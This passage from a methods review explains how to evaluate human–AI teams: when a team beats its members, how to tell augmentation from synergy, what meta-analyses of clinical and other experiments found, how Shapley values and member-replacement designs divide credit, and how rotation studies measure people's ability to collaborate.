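**Time and cost.** Researchers should record the person's working time as well as the total time. If an agent works alone for 50 minutes and the person then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the task takes an hour but only 10 minutes of the person's time. The cost includes the person's pay, the charge for running the AI system and any later work to correct mistakes.

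**Serious errors.** A team can have a high average score even if it occasionally makes a serious error. For example, a team that writes 99 excellent treatment plans and one with a fatal dose may have a higher average than a team that writes 100 adequate plans. Researchers should therefore count serious errors separately and decide in advance what qualifies as one.

Ordinary sessions may be too few to reveal such errors. If a team makes none in 30 sessions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The National Academies committee called for methods of testing teams at or beyond the limits of the AI system's competence. In a conference-planning task, for example, researchers could include a venue whose website gives the wrong capacity and record whether anyone notices before the team books it.

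To find out whether a person gained or lost skill by working with an AI system, researchers can test them alone on similar problems before and after the work, and again some weeks later. A comparison group that does the same work without AI shows how much people would have learned or forgotten anyway.

A team can produce better work while the person gets less practice. In the advertisement experiment, people with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits, and raters preferred the text their teams produced. Ju and Aral warn that teams that rely more on AI may get worse at tasks the AI does badly, such as choosing images, and recommend that people keep practising them. A 40-minute session can show that people practised less, but it can't show whether they lost any skill.

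Suppose that a writer's work is worth 60 points without AI and 75 with it. After a year with the AI system, the writer's work without it is worth only 50. If a share q of the writer's future work has to be done without AI, its average value will be

75(1 − q) + 50q = 75 − 25q

This is higher than the original 60 if q is below 0.6, so the loss of skill may seem acceptable. But the calculation assumes that the writer's work with AI stays at 75. If the writer also gets worse at spotting the AI system's mistakes, that figure will fall too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people have to maintain the skill of checking AI work deliberately, or their approval becomes "a signature on someone else's work". Researchers can measure this skill by asking people to review AI work with planted errors.

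A team may finish one task in a way that makes the next one harder. For example, an AI agent could write a working program that its human partner doesn't understand. A second task, such as adding a feature a week later, would show whether the team can build on its earlier work. Some teams should do the second task with the same AI system and others without it, because a person who can't change the program alone will be stuck if the system is unavailable.

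## Whether the team beats its members

Teams A and B both scored 80 in the earlier example, but only Team B beat both of its members. Let S(team), S(human) and S(AI) be the average scores of the team, the person alone and the AI system alone on the same tasks. The team shows augmentation if

S(team) > S(human)

and synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, if

S(team) > max[S(human), S(AI)]

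Augmentation is the relevant test when a person has to stay involved, for example because the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis. A manager who can assign the work to the person, the AI system or the team should look for synergy, because without it one member alone would do at least as well.

### Why a study needs three arms

A test for synergy needs three conditions: human alone, AI alone and team. Researchers often leave out the AI-alone condition, although it is usually the cheapest to run.

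In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians had good advice available and gained almost nothing from it, though the trial didn't test why. Without the score for GPT-4 alone, a hospital might conclude that GPT-4 had little to offer.

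Without a human-alone arm, a study can't measure how much the AI system changed the person's score. If a team scores 80 and the AI system alone scores 85, the AI system may have raised the person's score by 30 points or lowered it by 5.

### When the members disagree

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what a team must do to achieve synergy on yes-or-no questions. Suppose that the team keeps any answer on which the person and the AI system agree. Its answer can then differ from the AI system's only when the person overrides the AI, and from the person's only when the person accepts the AI's advice. Counting cases gives two equations:

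team − AI = correct overrides − harmful overrides

team − human = correct advice accepted − wrong advice accepted

In the second equation, "wrong advice accepted" means cases in which the person had the right answer and gave it up. Here is an example with 100 cases:

| Who is right alone | Cases | Team is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person | 10 | 7 |
| Only the AI system | 20 | 15 |
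| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

Out of 100 cases, the person alone gets 70 right and the AI system alone gets 80. The team overrides the AI system 12 times, correctly in 7 cases and harmfully in 5, so it gets 82 right, 2 more than the AI system alone. It accepts the AI system's advice over the person's own answer 18 times, correctly in 15 cases and wrongly in 3, so it gets 12 more right than the person alone. The team could get at most 90 right by choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong in the other ten cases.

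Synergy therefore requires that more than half of the overrides and more than half of the accepted advice be correct. If the AI system is the better member, researchers need to check only the overrides, because a team that beats the AI system also beats the person.

A lead of 2 in 100 cases is weak evidence because it rests on only 12 overrides. If each override had a 50% chance of being correct, at least 7 of 12 would be correct 39% of the time. If the true rate were 7 in 12, researchers would need about 280 overrides, and so about 2,300 cases, to detect the team's advantage reliably.

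The assumption that the team keeps any answer both members gave is easy to relax. Researchers add each shared error the team fixes to both gains and subtract each shared right answer it makes wrong. Questions with more than two options are harder to handle, because the members can disagree and both be wrong. In open-ended work, the method applies only to parts with a right answer, such as whether a venue is large enough.

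### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The last three columns below are calculated from the published counts. "Kept" is how often clinicians who were right stuck to their answer when the AI system was wrong, and "accepted" is how often clinicians who were wrong switched when the AI system was right.

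| Study | Clinician | AI | Final | Final minus better member | Kept | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | −3.0 points | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | −3.6 | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | −5.6 | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | −0.5 | 85% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | +9.4 | 90% | 81% |
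| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | +1.6 | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | +3.4 | 64% | 77% |

The final decisions beat both the clinicians and the AI system in three studies, and in all three the clinicians were better than the AI system to begin with. In the other four studies, the AI system was better. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system can prevent synergy by making people less willing to correct it.

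The counts fit the pattern but not that explanation. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians who had the right answer kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI system gave wrong advice, so they rarely gave in to it. They more often rejected its advice when it was right. With the knee scans, for example, they overrode the AI system too often, making 202 correct overrides and 238 harmful ones.

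The same habits also hurt the team more, relative to the AI system alone, as the AI system improves. Suppose that a new system gets 94 of the 100 cases above right. Both members are right in 67, only the person in 3, only the AI system in 27 and neither in 3. If the person still keeps 70% of their own right answers and accepts 75% of the AI system's, the team gets about 89 right. That is 7 points better than before, but the team has gone from 2 points above the AI system to 5 below. For the team to match the AI system, the person now has to be nine times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right, up from twice as likely with the old system.

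Seven studies can't establish the pattern by themselves. Five used simulated AI systems, and the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The clinicians always committed to an answer first, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports the same pattern in a much larger body of evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all with the three arms. It puts different scores on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

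| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team and human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team and better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team and better member, where the human was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team and better member, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team and better member, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Team and better member, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

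On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system 73% and the team 69%. People scored 81% at classifying birds, the AI system 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system.

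Only 34 of the results came from tasks in which people created something, so the evidence on open-ended work is limited. Nearly all the experiments gave the person the final decision, and only three assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI system in advance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analyzed the same experiments and offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in 2025). They point out that the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right, so people couldn't learn when the AI system tends to fail. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

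Teams with feedback averaged g = 0.12 relative to their better member, compared with −0.17 for teams without it, but the evidence for a real difference was weak. The gap was larger when the AI system explained its answers, averaging 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can learn which ones to believe. However, the 0.30 rests on 24 results, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. A testbed could test this by showing a random half of the teams the right answer after each case and comparing how the two groups perform in later rounds.

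All of these experiments predate most research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents find, read and combine the newer studies, and repeat the process as more appear. By late October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human–AI teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of their better member (g = −0.35).

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone. The finding about synergy is therefore based on a small and perhaps unusual part of the literature, and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 without the experiments with outlying results. Teams did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task, though experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents could also have misread some papers, although the researchers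 checked 30 at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check more.

### Experiments from 2026

Several recent experiments include all three arms. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used questions on knowledge, long texts and deception (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). Shi, Christ and colleagues asked people and models to judge, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026). Baek, Fu and colleagues had 69 participants in a classroom experiment decide how much stock a shop should order, and measured the resulting profits (*AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 2026).

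| Experiment | AI system | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini | 62.5% | about 63% | 64.5% |
| Baek and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.534 |

In the first experiment, people and the model answered separately, and software chose between their answers based on how confident each was. This shows how much there is to gain from combining their answers, though it isn't teamwork because they never interacted. GPT-5-mini was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so the software couldn't use confidence to identify which answers to replace. The gain was 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 questions.

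Shi and colleagues found a larger potential gain. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the 3,957 items, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. But help from the AI system made people's mistakes more like its own. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Help from Gemini, which split each item into smaller questions, had a similar effect. The group that received Gemini's help scored about one point higher than both members, but that difference could easily be chance.

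*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to study how people weigh advice. In its model, a person who uses the AI system's information optimally can't do worse for having it, though they gain less if they already know most of it. Real people who do worse with AI must therefore be giving its advice too much or too little weight.

The stock-ordering experiment is the clearest success. Some shipments never arrived, and the model sometimes kept counting them as on their way, while people noticed and ordered more. In medicine, the trial *From Tool to Teammate* found that, compared with using conventional resources, clinicians scored 9.9 points higher when an AI system gave a first opinion and 6.8 points higher when it gave a second opinion. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the trial did not show that clinicians working with the AI system did better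 than the system alone.

It is also useful to compare a human–AI team with a team of AI systems, because any partner might help by bringing different ideas. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), single-model groups scored about 65, groups that mixed two models 73, and groups that mixed people with AI 88. Variety among models therefore accounts for some of the human–AI groups' advantage over single-model groups, but probably not most of it. Shi and colleagues likewise found that errors overlapped less between people and a model than between two models.

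### Choosing fair baselines

Researchers usually identify the better member from the same results they use to judge the team, which makes the baseline too high. Suppose a person and an AI system would each get 70% right in the long run, and researchers test them on 100 different questions each. The higher of the two scores will average nearly 73%, because either member may be lucky. A team that is just as good as its members will then seem almost 3 points worse on average. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of questions to identify the better member and another to compare that member with the team. This is also closer to the choice faced by an employer, who has to decide who does the work before seeing the results.

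Averages can mislead in the other direction. Suppose one person scores 40 alone, another scores 80, and the AI system scores 65. If the first person copies the AI system and the second ignores it, their scores average 72.5. This beats both the people's average of 60 alone and the AI system's 65, yet neither human–AI pair has beaten its better member.

Baek and colleagues therefore also compared the teams with the better of each person's own score and the AI system's. The average gain was clear for only one of the three products. Nobody managed the same product both with and without the model, so the researchers couldn't measure individual gains, but they could calculate the minimum share of people who gained. If 70% of people would score below some level with the better of the two solo options, and only 20% of teams do, then at least 50% of people must have gained. This minimum ranged from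 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product. For the product with the lowest minimum, the average gain was slightly negative, so other participants probably did worse.

The conditions under which people or AI systems work alone can also bias the comparison. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 20 attempts at each question and used its most common answer, while three to five people answered once each. In the stock-ordering experiment, people working alone already had recommendations from a standard ordering formula. An AI system may also have different tools or information when it works alone. In two of Shi and colleagues' eight datasets, the models could search for information when tested alone but not when helping people, which makes the teams look worse. In the travel-planning comparisons described earlier, the autonomous agent instead had less information.

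A fair default is to give the AI system the same information, tools and computing budget whether it works alone or in the team. If cost matters, researchers can add another AI-only arm and spend on the AI system what they would have paid for the person's time.

The choice of tasks can build in synergy. For *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) wanted programming tasks that neither a person nor an AI system could do well alone. They kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of the examples and every leading model they tried solved at most 10%, with one attempt each. The AI systems then solved 0.67% of tasks alone, 45 programmers solved 18.89% alone, and the same programmers solved 31.11% with AI. The gain over the programmers is informative, but the gain over the AI systems follows largely from how the researchers chose the tasks. Today's models might solve many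 of these tasks, and then the result would no longer hold. Researchers who save their tasks can easily rerun the AI-alone test with a new model, but they also need new team sessions, because it would be unfair to compare the new model with a team that used an old one.

Some tasks have no solo baseline. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so a team that serves even one soup in an hour beats both of its members. Both meta-analyses exclude tasks like this. Researchers can instead compare the team with other teams, for example by replacing the AI system with a second person or a simple scripted partner.

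*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests 18 models with other language models as partners. It scores each model only on the tasks it can solve alone, so a failure is more likely to come from the teamwork than from a lack of skill. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 76.6 at the default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning. But this method leaves out the tasks where a model most needs a partner, and it scores different models on different sets of tasks.

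### Information decomposition

Scores show whether a team beat its members, but not whether it did so by combining what they knew. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a way to describe this. They start from mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells us about another. Learning how a fair coin landed, for example, provides one bit. Let H be what the person contributes, A what the AI system contributes, and Y the target, such as the right answer. The information that H and A together provide about Y has four parts:

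I(H, A; Y) = Red + Un(H) + Un(A) + Syn

Red is redundant information, which both members provide. Un(H) is information that only the human provides, and Un(A) is information that only the AI provides. Syn is synergistic information, which is available only from the two together.

Suppose there are two lights, each equally likely to be on or off. The person can see only the first, and the AI system only the second. If the question is whether the lights match, each can only guess alone, but together they can be certain. Their combined observations provide one bit of information about the answer, all of it synergistic.

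Researchers can estimate the information from the person, from the AI system and from both together. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so they also need a definition of redundancy. A common one is

Red = min[I(H; Y), I(A; Y)]

Now suppose the question is which lights are on. Each member knows one of the two bits, and they share no information. This definition gives one redundant bit, no unique bits and one synergistic bit, although it seems natural to say that each member has one unique bit. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that it can produce redundancy between unrelated sources, and they recommend repeating the analysis with a different kind of measure.

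Having synergistic information is also different from outperforming the team's members. When asked which lights are on, the pair can do better than either member alone just by pooling separate facts. When asked whether the lights match, the pair has one bit of synergistic information even if neither member speaks and both guess.

Researchers using this method also have to decide what counts as a part of the team, over what period to measure it, and what the target is. If the target is the right answer, they measure what the members could work out together, and if it is the team's result, they measure what was associated with success.

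These measures of synergy also need a lot of data. If the person, the AI system and the answer key can each take five values, there are 125 combinations, and a study with 200 tasks averages fewer than two tasks per combination. Chance patterns in so little data look like information and can inflate the estimate of synergy. Researchers have to correct for this bias and compare the result with a null model. For example, they can shuffle the AI system's answers among the tasks many times and check that the real data show more synergy than the shuffled data. The full calculation becomes impractical for teams with more than about five members.

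Riedl and Rosas illustrate the idea with an earlier study by Riedl and Weidmann, which also estimated people's ability to collaborate separately from their ability to work alone. People improved with AI even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that the AI had almost no information of its own to contribute on these questions, so the improvement must be mostly synergistic. But an AI that gets the final answer wrong may still supply a useful fact or rule out a bad option. People may also improve because they try a question again, so a comparison group that made a second attempt without AI would strengthen the argument.

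## Dividing credit among team members

A company deciding whether to keep paying for an AI system may want to know how much of its team's success is due to that system. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, call for methods that separate the contributions of people and AI systems that work together. Several methods exist, but they measure different things, so they can give different figures for the same team.

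Suppose that two people, P and Q, work with an AI system, A. Researchers test every combination of the three on equally hard versions of a task and get these average scores:

| Who takes part | Score |
|---|---|
| P alone | 20 |
| Q alone | 20 |
| A alone | 40 |
| P and Q | 50 |
| P and A | 60 |
| Q and A | 70 |
| All three | 100 |

### Removing or replacing a member

The simplest method is to remove one member and see how far the score falls. The full team scores 100, and without P it scores 70, so P's credit is 30. By the same method, Q's credit is 40 and A's is 50. The three credits add up to 120, which is more than the team's score.

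The extra 20 points come from double counting. P and Q score 50 together, 10 more than the sum of their solo scores, and Q and A also gain 10 by working together. Removing either member of such a pair loses the whole gain, so each member gets credit for all 10 points.

If members can stand in for each other, their credits instead add up to less than the team's total gain. *Having an AI on your team can increase performance* describes an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with a person working alone without AI, a pair did 0.24 standard deviations better, a person with AI 0.37 better, and a pair with AI 0.39 better. Taking the AI away from a pair that has it would therefore lower performance by 0.15, and taking away the second person would lower it by 0.02. These credits add up to 0.17, less than half of the 0.39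 gain from adding both. The 0.02 is also small enough to be due to chance.

Removing a member leaves a gap that an employer would normally fill, so replacing the member is often more useful. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, did this with a video game in which two-person teams have a minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. They had 110 teams play 12 rounds, and after the sixth round they replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI player.

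The AI player was better than most people. In *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024), Kogut says it collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round by itself, compared with 6.4 for people. But teams in which the AI replaced a person collected 8% fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than teams that kept both members, although adding up members' individual averages would predict a gain of about one ingredient a round. The 8% gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last.

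Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that after an AI player replaced a teammate, the remaining people became less productive and bumped into other players more often, though highly skilled teams did not suffer. The AI player's own output would have hidden this effect on its teammates. But the comparison teams kept their original members, so part of the loss may come from having any new partner. Kogut notes that all-human teams playing beside a team with an AI member also got worse, but they too had to adjust to an unfamiliar player on the screen.

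Researchers also have to decide what counts as removing a member that has several roles. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) tested a system in which language models of different sizes compete to carry out each task, judge each other's proposals and add to a shared memory. The smallest model rarely won the right to carry out a coding task, but it received fairly high credit because the researchers removed it from all of these roles at once. Removing it only as a candidate would have missed what it added as a judge and through the memory.

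### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share out exactly what a group achieves. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, he describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Imagine the members joining one at a time. Each gets credit for the points the score rises by when they join, and their Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

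| Order of joining | P adds | Q adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| P, A, Q | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Q, P, A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Q, A, P | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A, P, Q | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| A, Q, P | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The credits in each row add up to 100, so the averages do too. For a team of n members, the general formula for member i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

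The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the group's score, which is 0 for the empty group. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For A, the formula gives (1/3 × 40) + (1/6 × 40) + (1/6 × 50) + (1/3 × 50) = 45.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

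- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole team's score.
- **Symmetry:** two members who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two parts, a member's share of the total is the sum of their shares of the parts.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives three axioms because it folds the dummy condition into efficiency.

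The Shapley value also solves the problem of overlap. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, the AI added 0.37 when it joined a person working alone and 0.15 when it joined a pair, for an average of 0.26. Adding a second person contributed 0.24 without the AI and 0.02 with it, for an average of 0.13. The two averages sum to 0.39, the full gain of a pair with AI over a person working alone.

These axioms are reasonable conditions for a fair division, and a company could use them to share out a bonus. But they don't show that A physically produced 45 of the 100 points. Another fairness rule, such as dividing the score in proportion to solo ability, would give A 50 points on the same evidence.

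### Why the shares don't isolate teamwork

A Shapley value includes what a member can do alone. Of A's 45 points, 40 match its solo score. A second team could have members who score 25, 30 and 45 alone, with every combination scoring the sum of its members' solo scores. This team would also score 100 and have the same Shapley values as the first, so the values alone can't distinguish the two teams, even though the second team's members gain nothing from working together.

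Subtracting the solo scores helps only a little. In the original team, it leaves 5 points for P, 10 for Q and 5 for A, because the Shapley value splits each of the two 10-point joint gains equally within the pair. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace this equal split to the symmetry axiom. The split applies even if one member is entirely responsible for the gain. If Q asks good questions that would get 10 more points out of any AI system, while A treats everyone alike, A still receives half of their joint gain.

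P gains nothing from working with A, so Q may be the one with the special skill. But P may know the same things as A, or Q and A may happen to work well together. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to test Q with other AI systems and A with other people.

### Rotating people between teams

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, developed a way to do this with people. They tested each person's skill at three tasks, randomly assigned the person to several teams in turn, and checked whether those teams did better than their members' skills predicted. Any member could be the reason one team does better than predicted, but if four teams do and P is the only member they share, P is the most likely reason. Weidmann and Deming call such a person a team player.

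The tasks were finding the highest value of an unknown mathematical function, memorising words, pictures and stories, and completing patterns of shapes. Participants first did them alone online. They then visited a laboratory twice, about 11 days apart, and worked in two teams of three on each visit. The researchers ranked each session's participants by skill and gave every team one person from the top third, one from the middle and one from the bottom. This kept skill levels similar across teams, which made any other differences easier to see. The final sample had 255 people in 343 teams.

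The analysis has three steps:

1. For each task, a statistical model predicts a team's score from its members' scores on the same task alone.
2. The researchers subtract the prediction from the actual score and average the differences over the three tasks. The result, T, shows how far the team beat its prediction.
3. A person's team-player index is the average T of the teams they joined.

The indexes vary partly by chance, so Weidmann and Deming used another model to estimate how much people actually differ. Replacing an average person with one who was a standard deviation better as a team player raised the team's score by 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.026). This is about 65% of the effect of a similar increase in skill at the task. Without the adjustment for skill, the effect was 0.24, so roughly half of a person's effect on the team came from being good at the tasks.

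Team players scored somewhat higher on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes (r = 0.16), but did not stand out for intelligence, age, gender, education or personality. They may have encouraged others to try harder. In the memory task, most teams gave each member different material to memorise, so teammates couldn't help with the answers, but people still remembered more when their teammates were good at reading emotions.

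The main threat to these findings is error in the skill tests. If a test underestimates someone's skill, that person's teams will tend to score higher than predicted, and the person will look like a team player. Weidmann and Deming tried several corrections. Using all three skill scores to predict each task reduced the effect to 0.11, which was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. An additional correction for test error raised it to 0.16.

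They also tested whether the index predicted results on a new code-cracking task. Teams with a higher average index did better, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.185). Teams with at least one strong team player had a clearer advantage (p = 0.041), though this was one of several comparisons.

Observing each person in four teams is enough to show that people differ, but not to identify the best individuals. Suppose luck and teammates typically move a team's T by 0.5 standard deviations. Averaging over four teams reduces this noise to 0.25, which is still about twice the size of the effect. Reducing the noise to the size of the effect would take about 15 teams per person. People also drop out. In this case, 434 people completed the individual tests, but only 274 came to both laboratory visits.

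### Rotation with AI members

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, used rotation to study people who lead AI agents. Each of 249 people led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three agents built on GPT-4o. The teams solved hidden-profile puzzles like those described earlier, such as finding out why a machine had failed. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect their clues and judge how likely each of five answers was.

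About half of the leaders led people first and the rest led AI agents first, so that practice would not favour either kind of team. The researchers also wrote new puzzles, which could not have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Replacing an average leader with one a standard deviation better raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, whether the followers were people or AI. The effect was still about 0.55 after the researchers adjusted for the leader's typing speed, reasoning ability and skill at solving such puzzles alone. The leader effect is much larger than the team-player effect, probably because the leader controlled both the conversation and the final answer.

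People who led one kind of team well tended to lead the other well too. The correlation was 0.81 after the researchers corrected for noise in the two tests, and 0.69 after they also adjusted for the leaders' individual skills. Without the correction for noise, the figures were 0.67 and 0.52. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but they did not write more words.

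A leader's positive language, however, was more strongly linked to better results in human teams than in AI teams. Some leaders also found strong human followers better than AI followers at filtering information and suggesting ways to solve the puzzles. But testing a leader with AI followers cost $23, compared with $114 with human ones, and didn't require gathering a group of people at the same time.

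This experiment measures differences between people, because every AI follower used the same model. To measure how an AI system affects its teammates, researchers could reverse the design by randomly assigning several systems to many teams. After adjusting for how well each system does the task alone, they could check whether teams with a particular system consistently score higher than predicted.

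### What AI members make easier and people make harder

A researcher can put identical copies of an AI system into a hundred teams at once. The copies don't get tired, and unless the software saves memories, nothing carries over from their previous teams. Researchers can also swap one model for another while keeping the same people, and test every all-AI group without recruiting anyone.

Software also lets researchers replay a saved session from just before the AI system gave some advice, with another model advising instead. Jiang and colleagues warn that a changed message alters everything that follows and can add random variation, so researchers need to repeat each replay several times. If the next reply comes from a person, the replay stops there, because the recording can't show how that person would have answered different advice. Asking the same person to continue doesn't solve this,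 since they remember the original session.

People learn from one session to the next, which can distort the credit. In the example, P and Q score 50 without A, so A's removal credit is 50. If P and Q work with A first and learn a method that raises their later score as a pair to 60, A's credit falls to 40 because it taught them something useful. Varying the order of sessions spreads the effects of general practice and tiredness evenly, but it doesn't fully remove this carry-over, because what P and Q learn from A may help them as a pair more than what they learn from each other helps the full team. Researchers can use new people for each combination, but this requires more recruits and adds variation between them. The result then describes a typical person in P's role rather than P.

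The number of combinations grows quickly. A team of n members has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, counting single members and the full team, and each member belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them:

| Team size | Groups to test | Groups that include a given member | Orders of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 31 | 16 | 120 |
| 6 | 63 | 32 | 720 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 | 3,628,800 |

Even the three-member example requires 140 sessions if researchers run 20 for each group. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, each removal credit will still have a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

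A common shortcut is to test a random sample of the orders in which members could join the team. *Crowd IQ* (2024) does this to estimate how much each person adds to a crowd's combined score on an intelligence test. The method works well when people answer separately and software combines their answers, because researchers can use the same answers to score any group. If members talk to each other, researchers have to run a new session for each new group, even with sampling.

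Jiang and colleagues propose a method that needs no new sessions. Their software uses a language model to trace each part of the final answer that earns points back through the messages to the agents that supplied it. It then works out which sets of agents were enough to produce each part and applies the Shapley rule. In a test with three AI agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing all the groups, equivalent to one call instead of seven. The two methods ranked the agents similarly (rank correlation 0.81).

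This would be useful for teams that include people, who can't repeat a session as if for the first time. But the tests involved only AI agents, and the results depend on a language model's judgement of which message led to which idea. The method also credits members for their visible contributions, which may not reflect how much the team would suffer if they were absent or failed. In more complex teams, Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content but whose failures greatly lowered the score.

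### When the work can't be divided

One objection to these methods is that when members' work is interdependent, there may be no fact about how much of the result is due to each member. For example, if a person and an AI score 100 points together in the Forced Coordination kitchen of *Overcooked-AI*, removing either one loses all 100.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *The Shapley Value* that when every member of a group is essential, removing any one of them loses everything the group would have earned, so the group can't credit each member with the full loss. The Shapley value gives each cook 50 points only because the symmetry axiom requires equal shares. The shares would be the same if one cook had planned every move and the other had only followed instructions.

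The objection is right about dividing the score. For teams like this, "the AI system contributed 50%" describes a rule for sharing credit, not a discovery about the team. It doesn't follow that the AI cook has no measurable effect. Researchers can still ask what would happen if someone else took its place, and the answer depends on who that is. Suppose they try several replacements with the same kind of human partner:

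| Who replaces the AI cook | Team's score | Effect of having the original AI cook |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | +100 |
| A simple scripted cook | 60 | +40 |
| A human beginner | 80 | +20 |
| A newer AI system | 120 | −20 |

All four effects can be true at once. They don't need to add up to a particular total, because each compares two whole teams instead of dividing one team's score. A company deciding whether to upgrade needs the last row, and one deciding whether to hire a person needs the row above it. The first row matters only if the alternative is to leave the post empty.

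The effect also depends on the teammates and how long they have had to adjust. In the Super Mario experiment, replacing a person with the AI player lowered team performance by 8% in the first round but no longer lowered it by the sixth, and the most skilled players' teams performed slightly better after the change. Researchers reporting such an effect therefore need to say what replaced the member, who the teammates were and how long the new team had practised.

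## Ability to collaborate, apart from ability to do the task

When a team's score rises after one member replaces another, the newcomer may be better at the task, better at working with others, or both. Researchers have two main ways to tell these abilities apart. They can test people alone and with an AI system, then use a statistical model to estimate each ability. Or they can give an AI system only team tasks that it has already solved alone, so that any failure is less likely to come from a lack of skill at the task.

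### Item response theory

The statistical approach builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its basic formula gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

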